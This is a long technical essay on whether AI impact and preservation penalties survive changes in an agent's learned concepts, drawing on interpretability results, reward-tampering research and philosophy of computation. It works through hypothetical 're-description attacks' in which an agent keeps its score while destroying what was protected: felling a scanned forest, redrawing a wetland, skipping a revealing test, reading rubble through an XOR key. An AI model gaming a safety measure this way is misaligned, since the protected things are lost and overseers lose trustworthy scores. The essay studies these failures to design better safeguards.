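Training a larger dictionary on the same network often produces different concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier case of feature splitting, in which one latent for base64 text (computer data written as letters and digits) became three in a larger dictionary. If larger dictionaries only split concepts, they would describe the same things in more detail, and researchers might eventually reach a complete list of basic concepts.

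To test this, Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with sizes from 768 to 98,304 latents. They then moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some reduced the error in reconstructing the activations, which meant that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others increased the error because they duplicated what was already there. Next, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions in another autoencoder's dictionary. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so the latents in the large dictionaries were not basic units.

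Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts. In an illustration by Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary has six latents, one for each of three colors and three shapes, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination of color and shape. The penalty on active latents favors the combinations because a blue square then activates one latent instead of two.

This difference could make a preservation term ineffective. Suppose a shelf holds nine toys, one for each combination of three colors and three shapes, and the structure measure counts the latents that at least one toy activates. An agent throws away six toys, keeping the red circle, the green square and the blue triangle. The score stays at 6 under the small dictionary, because every color and shape is still present, but falls from 9 to 3 under the large one.

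The network is the same in both cases. Any dictionary a designer uses to compute the score is part of the description d, so replacing it can change the score even if the agent has learned nothing new. Ognev and colleagues cite findings that separately trained dictionaries disagree on most latents even when they are the same size and differ only in their random starting points.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. This is sensible advice for studying a network, but when the task is to protect the toys, choosing a size means deciding which losses count.

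### Single neurons as units

Using single neurons would avoid the choice of dictionary size, because the network fixes how many there are. Researchers had largely given up on this because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a language model's computations as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder latents. They then used single neurons as the units in a method for tracing circuits, the connected parts of a network that cause a particular behavior.

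This result weakens the case that researchers must build a dictionary before they can find usable concepts, but it doesn't show that two networks have the same neurons. A new dictionary doesn't affect a measure attached to a neuron, but a new model does. If an agent replaces its network with a larger one, the neuron that responded to frogs is gone, and someone has to find out which neuron or group of neurons now responds to them.

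### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can also make excellent predictions without the concepts that people would use to explain them. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted where planets would go next almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means no error). The simulated planets followed Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them.

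The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force itself. For each of five samples of solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best matched the network's answers. The program found five different formulas, all nonsensical, including one that depended only on the mass of one body. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

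Similarly, networks trained on Othello games nearly always proposed legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained one to report the positions of the pieces, it often gave a wrong board on which the same moves were legal. The network had retained enough information about the board to predict the next move. A wildlife model could likewise treat two ponds as the same because they lead to the same predictions, even if one contains a rare frog that seldom appears on camera.

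A follow-up traced part of the orbit result to the network's design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noted that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate codes and had to learn from scratch which codes were neighbors. It learned this only roughly. They trained new networks on continuous coordinates and simpler orbits, and varied how many past positions each network could use. Probes then looked for the force on the planet and for the shape of its elliptical orbit:

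| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a short memory, the network represented forces, as Newton did, but with a long memory it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, which is closer to the work of the earlier astronomer Johannes Kepler. The length of the memory, an engineering setting, determined which concept the network represented precisely. The networks with longer memories also predicted more accurately, so choosing the best predictor would have favored ellipses over forces.

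Huh and colleagues could reply that these networks had only one task, and that their argument predicts more freedom in which concepts a model learns when it has few tasks. This is a good reply, and a model that also had to launch rockets might well need the concept of force. But it means a designer can't infer an agent's concepts from the accuracy of its predictions alone.

### Attaching a measure to a learned feature

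A broad feature is more likely to survive an upgrade than a narrow one, but it may protect less. If the measure depends on a feature for "animal", the agent could replace the frogs with ducks. A feature for frogs of kind C would prevent this, but a new model is more likely to rearrange such a fine distinction, especially if it uses different sensors. There is little direct evidence of how large this risk is for agents. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models (2026)* describes convergence among models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored.

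Two models could represent the similarities between photos identically and still differ in what they classify as a frog. Both could place every photo at the same point, so that all the distances match, while only one classifies tadpoles as frogs. A pond with 12 adults and 3,000 tadpoles would then contain 12 frogs under one model and 3,012 under the other. If all the adults died, the first count would fall to zero, while the second would fall by 0.4%.

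Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose a feature activates for frogs and also for toads at dusk. It might represent frogs and sometimes activate in error, or it might correctly represent "frog or toad at dusk". *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* argues that correlations between models can't settle such questions, and that researchers need to study how a system uses its representations. The weak agreement on causal effects in the shared dictionary is one sign that this matters in practice.

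Two models' concept boundaries are most likely to differ in unusual cases, and the standard tests contain few of these. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action (2026)* points out that two representations may match on one set of inputs and differ elsewhere, so any claim of convergence depends on the inputs. Wikipedia pictures and web pages mostly show ordinary frogs and forests. An agent could put frogs in cold storage or grow a forest of cloned saplings under lamps, and it would have a reason to if the preservation measure scored such cases highly. A test of the measure would have to compare the old and new models on states like these, including ones nobody has photographed.

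## Re-description attacks, which keep the score and destroy the thing

An agent can keep a preservation score high by leaving the frogs alone, or by replacing them with something that its world model also classifies as frogs. A re-description attack is a course of action that destroys what the designers wanted to protect without lowering the score. In this example, the frogs are gone, but the present score, m(d′(s)), is no lower than the baseline. Here d′ is the description the agent uses to compute the score. It may be a new description, or it may be the original, d, with a gap nobody noticed.

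A re-description attack can occur without malice. A training process that keeps whatever scored well can produce one even if nothing in the system represents it as a trick.

### What an attack needs

An attack requires a description that the agent learned or can adjust. Exact rules, such as a program that compares the primary keys in a database, leave little to exploit. An attack also requires pressure to raise reward, which can come from planning, from reinforcement learning or from an engineer who keeps the best-scoring of several models. The third requirement is that nobody independently checks the thing being described. A warden who walked around the pond every week would notice missing frogs whatever the agent's model contained.

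A heavier penalty can increase an agent's incentive to cheat. Suppose an agent earns 10 for draining a pond and would normally incur a penalty of P. Without cheating, it gets 10 − P if it drains the pond and zero if it leaves the pond alone. An attack that avoids the penalty gets it the full 10. Compared with its better option without cheating, it gains the smaller of P and 10, minus whatever it loses by carrying out the attack. Raising P from 2 to 15 stops an agent that can't cheat from draining the pond, but for one that can, it raises the gain from cheating, before subtracting those losses, from 2 to 10.

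### Accidents, tampering and adversarial inputs

An ontological crisis can end with the same drained pond, but the cause is different. When an agent adopts a molecular model because it predicts better, the effect on the score is accidental, and the change may as easily create a false penalty as remove a real one. In an attack, the reward helps select the description or the plan, so the errors favor the agent.

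*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of tampering. An agent may alter the reward function, directly or by influencing the feedback that trains it, or it may falsify the information the function receives. In one example, an agent that should collect diamonds can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The paper distinguishes tampering from cases where an agent reaches states that an intact reward function overrates. A re-description attack can likewise leave the reward function's code and the camera untouched.

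The standard defense against faked observations makes the agent's description of the world more important. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed computing an agent's score from its learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that knows it has covered its lens with pictures would then gain nothing from them. But the designer must write the goal before the model exists, as specifications to match against structures in it, and Hibbard accepted that these specifications might match nothing.

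Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, since otherwise the agent could exploit belief states that the function misinterprets. In their example, one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches models, a reward function that uses these numbers will encourage the opposite behavior. They also show that an agent has no incentive to influence its future model if it plans as though it will keep its current one, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects nothing outside the agent. Planning this way safeguards against an agent rewriting its own ontology for gain, but it doesn't stop the agent from exploiting existing errors.

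An adversarial input is an input optimized to fool a classifier. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) produced a mosaic of colored blocks that an image classifier labeled a tabby cat with probability 0.99. The classifier did not change during the test, and no real cat was affected. A re-description attack may exploit the same kind of error, but the agent's actions change the world and destroy the protected thing, and the agent's model may later learn from the results.

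### A scanned forest

The simplest form of attack substitutes a record or replica for the original. Suppose a forest has 40 species of tree, an agent would earn 100 for felling it, and the penalty is 5 for each species lost. Felling the whole forest would incur a penalty of 200, so the agent leaves it standing. But the agent's world model learned about trees mostly from photographs and three-dimensional scans, and its feature for "oak" responds as strongly to a detailed scan as to an oak. The agent spends 3 on scanning the forest, fells every tree and keeps the scans on display. The measure still counts 40 species, so the agent incurs no penalty and nets 97.

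The agent need not have a single false belief. It may correctly predict the stumps, the price of timber and the contents of the disk. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* makes a similar point about an agent that gets its webcam to show many pictures of diamonds, which is not the same as making diamonds. Hibbard noted that people who watch a film update their models of make-believe worlds and not their model of the real one. A good world model would probably also keep scans and trees apart, because scans don't drop leaves. That helps only if the designer attached the measure to a feature that makes the distinction. (Whether a perfect living copy of the forest would also count as a loss depends on whether the designers cared about the original's history.)

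### A smaller wetland

An agent may also redraw the boundary of the protected thing. Suppose the measure is the number of frogs per hectare of wetland, and the model classifies land as wetland if it floods in spring. The wetland covers 100 hectares and has 3,000 frogs, or 30 per hectare. The driest 60 hectares hold only 1,200 of them. If the agent drains this land, the frogs there die and the model no longer classifies it as wetland. The remaining 40 hectares hold 1,800 frogs, so the score rises from 30 to 45.

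Recomputing the baseline inside the new boundary makes matters worse. Those 40 hectares had 45 frogs per hectare all along, so the measure then shows no change.

The total number of frogs would reveal the fall from 3,000 to 1,800, but a total can rise just because the system's boundary moves outward. If the agent adopts a model that treats the wetland and a neighboring lake with 1,500 frogs as one system, the count becomes 3,300. Recomputing the baseline does help here, since the larger system used to have 4,500 frogs.

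### Every molecule kept

Biochemists blend chilled tissue to extract proteins without destroying them. An agent could blend 12 frogs the same way and seal the mixture in a cold jar. If the structure measure is assembly, a total calculated from each molecule's assembly index and number of copies, killing the frogs this way would hardly change the score, because almost every molecule would still be there.

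This attack keeps the score at one level of description while destroying, at another, the thing the score was meant to protect. It can also work by moving to a coarser level of description. An agent could replace an old forest with a plantation that absorbs the same amounts of carbon and water, and a score based on a model of those flows would not fall. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a harmless example of the same dependence, in which a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation and distance measure.

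### Moths in two valleys

An agent that learns from its own surveys can choose what to survey. Suppose the moths in two valleys look identical. The agent is 90% sure from their behavior that they are separate species, each found in only one valley. It earns 10 for clearing one valley and loses 20 if a species dies out. But its species list separates two kinds only after a survey records a difference between them.

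If the agent takes genetic samples, there is a 90% chance that it will find two species and have to leave the valley alone, and a 10% chance that it will find one and earn 10, so its expected reward is 1. If it takes only photographs, it records one species, clears the valley and earns 10, so it has a reason to avoid the genetic test. An agent scored on its actual beliefs would expect 10 − 0.9 · 20 = −8 from clearing the valley without a test, so it would either test first or leave the moths alone.

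Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, produced this behavior in a small grid world. A robot could collect money, worth 10 if its proper career was banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its proper career was medicine, and each step cost 0.1. It could learn which career was proper by asking a parent. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the robot's model already implied this. But until it asked, its learning rule gave each career a probability of one half. The robot went straight for the money without asking, for an expected reward of ½ · 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under its learning rule, but its reward was −0.1 according to the answer the parents would have given.

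Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the agent's choices affect which reward function it can expect to learn. In an uninfluenceable process, the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not choose. Making the process uninfluenceable is a good remedy if there is a fact about whether the moths are one species. It is less clear how to apply this remedy when several sets of categories predict equally well and the agent's data determines which one the model learns.

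An agent can keep its score by looking away, as well as by choosing the wrong test. TurnTrout pointed out that an agent that loses track of objects out of view could start something harmful, stop watching, and later find what looks like a new object in the old one's place, so no object would appear to have changed.

An agent may not need to plan any of this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that can make their task easier by changing their own future inputs. In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, and predicting one badly made the other easier to predict later. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. Adding an outer process that copied the most successful learners could produce ones that did. Moving learners between copies of the environment removed the effect in this test but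 did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

### Which measures are most exposed

| Measure | Main exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whitelisting and counts of kinds | Records, chosen experience | A learned classifier determines what is present |
| Relative reachability | Replicas, chosen experience | Similar states earn credit, and the agent can't lose a state its model lacks |
| Averages, such as frogs per hectare | Redrawn boundary | Removing the poorest part raises the average |
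| Entropy | Redrawn boundary | Order can increase inside while disorder increases outside, as with a refrigerator |
| Logical depth and compressed file size | Records | They apply to a string, which a scan can supply |
| Assembly | Switched level | Dead tissue can contain the same molecules |

Some measures resist particular attacks. A scan of a forest would score poorly on assembly, because a hard disk does not contain the forest's molecules. A count of whole living frogs would fall if the frogs were blended. Using the two measures together would protect against both attacks, but they could still fail to detect a redrawn boundary.

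### Evidence from learned rewards and world models

No one appears to have directly tested whether an agent will re-describe a protected structure to avoid a preservation penalty. The evidence comes from similar cases in which an optimizer exploits a learned reward function or world model. In the closest case, a reward model confuses one object with another.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer scored each attempt from eight camera frames and the written instruction. After training, the robot opened the correct drawer 10.2 percentage points more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer and failed the task 10.9 points more often. Training on the simulator's record of the drawers raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from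 zero. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

The usual checks would have approved this reward model. Success rose during training, and Robometer was good at telling successes from failures overall. The trouble was that most failures were obvious ones, such as a robot that opened nothing. Before training, successes had an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. For gentle optimization that keeps the new policy close to the old one, Luo and colleagues use this rule:

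rate of growth of outcome c = E[r | c] − E[r]

Here r is the reward, E[r | c] is its average when outcome c occurs, and E[r] is its average over all the attempts that c can replace. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of its competitors, even if it scores below a real success. In a stacking task, the rule correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong block. Such errors rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

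Under this rule, training can favor scanning and felling the forest even if the scan scores lower than a living forest. If most of the agent's plans damage the forest and score badly, training will favor both the plans that leave it standing and the plans that scan and fell it. A designer who saw more forests surviving might conclude that the measure was working.

Tian and colleagues tested planners that search a learned world model for actions leading to a goal. In one test, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. In each of 30 rounds, the planner tried 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and searched near them in the next round. The experimenters also ran each round's best plan in the real simulator. Success across 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 rounds, success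 fell to 28%.

Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven eventually failed between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved in an earlier round. The other six lost at most 8%, so longer planning is not always harmful. Where it did harm, the model's predictions were little help in detecting the failures. In the door task, predicted cost distinguished failing plans from working ones with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted final scenes nearly always looked as realistic as genuine ones.

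Tian and colleagues largely repaired the planner with a small network that infers from the predicted scenes which actions would have caused them. Penalizing plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones raised success from 39% to 76%. This check would probably not catch the scanned forest, because the agent correctly predicts that it will end up with stumps and a disk. The wrong-drawer result is a better analogue in this respect, because the robot did open a drawer and the error was in the reward model's interpretation of the scene.

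The survey *World Models* (2026) uses the term model exploitation for behavior that earns high reward in a learned model but fails in reality. The same problem worries researchers who train robots inside learned video models, where an imagined grasp may succeed although the same movements would miss the real object. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) limited these errors by starting some imagined attempts close to the critical moment and by updating the video model as the robot's behavior changed. Average success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 40.5% before this training to 69.5% after it, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method. *WoVR*'s video model was also larger and more accurate, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from preventing exploitation.

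Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific remedy in *HaWMPO*. They estimated how unreliable each imagined clip was and reduced its reward accordingly. Their average success rate was 63.7%, compared with 56.8% and 60.9% for two other methods that used video models. The improvement is consistent with exploitation but modest.

Language models can also improve on a score while getting worse at what it was meant to measure. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's reward climbed during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model's score on its training rubric rose to 72%, while its score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% and then declined.

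An imperfect measure doesn't always cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so an optimizer has nothing to exploit. A model that counted two extra frogs in every pond would be harmless for the same reason, but one that counted photographs of frogs as frogs would be dangerous if taking photographs were easier than keeping the frogs alive.

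The closest thing to a direct test of a structure penalty is Wainwright and Eckersley's experiment in the SafeLife grid worlds. They penalized agents for every cell that differed from its starting state. Some levels contained "spawners", which keep producing new living cells at random. The agents reduced their penalty by destroying newly generated patterns to restore the original grid, and in otherwise empty areas they destroyed the spawners themselves. This was not a re-description attack, because the experimenters had fixed the description in advance and the problem was using the starting state as the baseline.

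### Correction or attack

Calling a re-description an attack seems to assume that the old description was right. Biologists have sometimes described the male and female of one species as two species, and an agent that discovers such a mistake should be free to correct it. If every change that lowers a penalty counts as an attack, the agent has to preserve its designers' errors.

The definition avoids part of this objection because it refers to the thing the designers meant to protect, not to their description of it. Suppose the moths in the two valleys really are one species. Clearing one valley does not destroy what the designers cared about if they wanted to protect species, but it is a loss under either classification if they wanted to protect the moths in that valley. No discovery about trees, however, would show that the designers of a forest reserve had meant to protect a hard disk.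 The definition is hard to apply when the designers never settled what they meant.

One possible test is whether the agent gains from the change in description. A gain is a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the change is an attack, because a true discovery may also benefit the agent. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about systems that change their own inputs. A collision alarm changes its inputs whenever a warned driver avoids a crash, which is the alarm's purpose. They distinguish good changes from bad ones by whether the change serves the intended goal, so applying their test requires already knowing that goal.

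A better question is whether the prospect of gain influenced the change. Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to remove that influence. If an agent is told to maximize the reward written in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what would have been in the envelope had nobody turned the agent on, writing a message achieves nothing. In the grid world, an agent built this way went for the stethoscope and earned 0.9. Similarly, a designer could ask which categories a model would have learned from a survey planned in advance by someone with nothing to gain from clearing the valley.

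The result depends on that plan. Armstrong and colleagues chose asking the mother as the default and then treated her answer as correct. A survey plan limited to photographs would merge the two moths even if the agent manipulated nothing. A model might also classify scans as trees without an incentive to do so. So the test can detect steering but can't show that a description is right.

Another proposal is to ask whether informed designers would accept the change. This works well for the scanned forest, since hardly anyone who saw the stumps would accept the disk. It is harder to apply if the agent supplies the information or changes the designers' views. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if it had already turned him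 into a conspiracy theorist. Using his later preferences rewards the system for changing him. His original preferences block the manipulation, but relying on them would also hold someone to bad preferences they might later have questioned.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose judgment should count. Each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the agent could do nothing. They also found that the influence could seem desirable if the same mathematical problem was given a different story. If so, no formula based only on the structure of the problem can always separate correction from attack.

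An agent that wrongly accepts an attack may eliminate a species, whereas rejecting a valid correction only delays the clearing of a valley until someone checks. It therefore seems reasonable to let the agent use a new description for prediction immediately, but to require approval, based on evidence it did not choose, before it does anything the old description would have penalized. This would slow useful work and give the agent a reason to influence whoever grants approval. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

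## Why almost any state can be read as containing a given structure

A re-description attack normally exploits a particular gap in a model, such as a failure to distinguish an oak from a scan of one. An agent that could use any map as its description wouldn't need a gap. It could choose one that maps a drained pond to the list "four frogs each of kinds A, B and C", and so keep the score it had before the draining. Philosophers faced the same problem in two older debates, about what we can learn about the world from physics and about whether a rock can run a program. They tried to rule out the absurd maps, and a designer could use their restrictions.

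### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, not the qualities of the things in it. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that, on this view, we know almost nothing about that world.

Two collections have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that a relation holds between members of one exactly when a matching relation holds between their partners in the other. Newman's example is a group of people and a map of who knows whom, with a dot for each person and a line between acquaintances. The people and the dots have the same structure, although knowing someone is a different relation from being joined by a line.

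If someone claims only that *some* relation gives a collection a certain structure, without saying which, the claim is true of any collection with enough members, because a relation can be any list of pairs. *Is Structure Not Enough* concludes that observation could then reveal only how many things there are.

Suppose a pond has a food chain in which herons eat frogs, frogs eat spiders and spiders eat flies. An agent drains the pond and leaves four stones in the mud. If we number the stones and define a relation that holds between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, the stones have the same structure as the food chain. A measure that depended only on whether some relation had this structure would give the stones the maximum score.

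Excluding relations made from a list as fakes hardly helps, because other relations can supply the same structure. Newman considered this exclusion, and called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. He then took four events named a, α, β and γ, and looked for a relation that connects a to each of the others and connects nothing else. "Has a name from a different alphabet" does this, and it is more than a list. For the stones, "is the next one down in weight" is a physical relation that anyone can check with scales, and it arranges four stones of different weights in a chain.

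Newman thought Russell could not avoid this problem by counting only important relations. If all we know about relations is what they connect, we have no basis for comparing their importance. He concluded that Russell had to accept that we know at least one relation directly, such as one event being causally next to another. Requiring a specific relation, such as "eats", does rule out some states, because stones do not eat one another. But the designer then has to write "eats" into the measure, and the agent's world model has to contain it.

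### A rock that runs every program

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about processes. He argued that every ordinary physical system open to its surroundings, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996) lays out the argument and then attacks it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

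Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a machine that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly. So the seven minutes give seven separate sets of physical states, s₁ to s₇. Now define

A = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇,  B = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

and the rock goes through ABABABA, as the machine should. Nothing depends on the choice of machine. If a biologist models a frog as alternating between resting and hunting, the rock implements the frog. A more elaborate model only needs a different grouping of the same physical states.

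### The structure moves into the key

A garden has eight plots in a row, some of them planted with shrubs. A sensor reports 1 for each plot that has something at least a meter high and 0 for the rest, which gives the reading x = 10110010. An agent then bulldozes the garden, leaving heaps of rubble that give the reading y = 01100001. The structure measure counts the plots whose current reading matches x, so it falls from 8 to 3.

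The operation XOR compares two strings digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The agent computes a key:

| | |
|---|---|
| Garden, x | 10110010 |
| Rubble, y | 01100001 |
| Key, k = x XOR y | 11010011 |
| Rubble read with the key, y XOR k | 10110010 |

If the agent's decoder, the rule it uses to read a structure off a physical state, is "XOR with k", the rubble scores 8. A suitable key exists for any rubble and any garden of the same size, and a different key would turn this rubble into a line of Shakespeare of the right length. The information about where the shrubs stood is now in the key, and any other rubble of the same size would work as well with its own key.

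If the agent recomputes the baseline with the new decoder, the original garden, read with the key, comes out as 01100001, which matches the planting in only three plots. The agent would then record an improvement from 3 matching plots to 8.

### Requiring the right causes and counterfactuals

Chalmers replies to Putnam that a physical system implementing a machine must follow the machine's rules in situations that could have occurred, as well as in those that did. If a rule is that state P leads to state Q, then the system must go to a state that stands for Q whenever it is in one that stands for P, however it got there. The rock fails this test because slightly different weather might have put it in a different physical state at 12:03. Putnam's construction also fails for machines with states that never came up in those seven minutes, since it assigns nothing to them.

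This requirement also rules out the XOR decoder. Suppose watering makes shrubs spread into a neighboring gap. In the real garden, plot 2 is a gap between two shrubs, so watering would fill it. In the rubble, plot 2 holds a heap, which the decoder reads as a gap because the key flips that plot. For the decoder to read a shrub there after watering, the heap would have to disappear, but watering doesn't remove rubble. A scan of a forest on a disk fails for a similar reason, because nothing in the file grows or burns when it should.

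Chalmers shows that the requirement is weaker than it looks. A rock would meet it if it had a clock, meaning a part that reliably runs through a sequence of states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Different dial settings can stand for different starting states, and the clock supplies the steps. Any system with both parts implements every automaton that takes no input, including what the automaton would have done from other starting states. Automata that take input are harder to implement this way, but a system that also keeps a record of its inputs implements every automaton with the same outward behavior as the system. If such a system always printed zero, it would implement a machine that tests whether each number is prime and prints zero either way. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it as long as the machine's state is treated as a single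 undivided thing.

Chalmers proposes splitting the state into components, each in its own region of space, and requiring that they affect one another as the machine's rules specify. A system contrived to meet this requirement without really having the structure must store the previous state of every component in every other one. With three components, it triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, so nobody will encounter one. Chalmers still thinks such a system should not count as having the structure. He suggests also requiring each transition to have a uniform mechanism, but does not settle how to define one.

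This version of the test seems quite strong for a wetland. Frogs, reeds and insects occupy different places, and removing the frogs has to change the insects. But a computer that simulated the wetland, with a separate region of memory for each part, could also pass. Chalmers would welcome that result, since his paper defends the idea that running the right program could be enough for a mind, but a conservation agency would not want to replace a marsh with a simulation.

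The counterfactual test helps only if the measure includes it. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues for a weaker result than Putnam's: over a limited period, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, the sequence of states it passes through while running a program. Most structure measures use only a snapshot or a log, so the agent only has to supply a trace to satisfy them. To check counterfactuals, the agent must predict what would follow if someone removed the frogs, and those predictions come from the same world model that may change. Passing the test also doesn't show that only one description fits. The philosopher Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at once.

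### Requiring natural properties

The metaphysician David Lewis put the restriction on the properties a description may use. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983), any class of things counts as a property, however miscellaneous, so any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Only a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another, and the property bears on what they can cause. Lewis contrasts a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Density and chemistry change abruptly at Bruce's edge but not at the chunk's.

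In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) responds to another argument of Putnam's, that almost any consistent theory comes out true of almost any large enough world on some interpretation of its words. Lewis replies that natural things and classes are more eligible to be what our words mean, which rules out most of the interpretations. He credits Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument.

Under this rule the XOR decoder does badly. It defines a shrub as "a tall thing in plots 3, 5 or 6, or the absence of a tall thing in plots 1, 2, 4, 7 or 8", which amounts to a list. Putnam's state A, which combines four unrelated minutes of a rock's history, does no better. Chalmers declined to use this objection because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes skeptics who go further and think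 naturalness is only a projection of human concerns onto the world. This would matter less to a designer than to a metaphysician, since the designer is trying to protect something humans care about.

A more practical difficulty is that Lewis's most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Cats and puddles are much less natural, because it takes long chains of definitions to connect them to physics, though the chains for junk classes are far longer. A rule that simply preferred the more natural description would choose a description in terms of particles over one in terms of frogs. Lewis avoids this problem for language by weighing naturalness against how well an interpretation fits what people say and think, though he admits that how to balance the two is vague. A preservation term would similarly need to weigh naturalness against evidence of what the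 designers meant by "frog".

Putnam would object that "natural" is one more word someone can reinterpret. Lewis replies that an interpretation has to *conform* to the restriction, not just make a sentence about it true. Likewise, in software, a designer gains little by adding the statement "frogs are a natural kind" to a world model that the agent can reinterpret. The program that computes the score has to reject unnatural descriptions.

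### Charging for the length of the decoder

Lewis's chains of definitions suggest a simpler rule, subtracting a penalty for each bit of a decoder's length. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives the philosophical background, using pictures made of 900 black or white dots, some of which show five black bars speckled with random errors. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 …" takes far fewer if there are few errors. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list.

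According to a footnote, a general system needs a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and such names are themselves 900 bits long. Naming six pictures A to F and sending one letter only looks much shorter than 900 bits. The XOR decoder hides the content in the same way, because its key is left out of the bit count.

With the key on the bill, the trick stops paying. Let each extra bit of decoder cost c points. The key has 8 bits and raises the garden's score by 5, so at c = 1 the agent loses 8 to gain 5, even before paying for the instruction to apply the key. In general,

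length of decoder ≥ K(x | y) − constant

where K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. Whatever the rubble doesn't reveal about the garden, the decoder has to contain. Suñé and Martínez derive a criterion for real patterns from this kind of conditional complexity. The designer must also fix the programming language, or a contrived one could make the key almost free.

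*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) combines a penalty for longer interpretations with Chalmers's requirement. An interpretation must map the physical states to the machine's states, and the machine's inputs to things someone could do to the system, so that the counterfactuals match. The criterion then selects the least complex interpretation that meets this requirement. The combination is better than either part alone, because a length penalty by itself has a serious weakness.

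The weakness is that a decoder which actually finds the structure in the state can be very long. Wallace, discussing real patterns in physics, notes that a full description of a system of about 10²⁴ atoms takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, for the position and velocity of each atom. A program that found frogs in those numbers would have to specify what makes an arrangement of atoms a frog. Suppose this took 100 million bits. A list assigning each of 12 frogs to one of three kinds takes only about 19 bits, so a program that ignores the pond and always prints the list is millions of times shorter. Requiring correct answers in counterfactual cases rules out that program, since it would print the same list if a frog died. The requirement is less effective against a program that prints the list only if there is water in the pond, which responds correctly to draining but would still print the list if poison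 killed the frogs.

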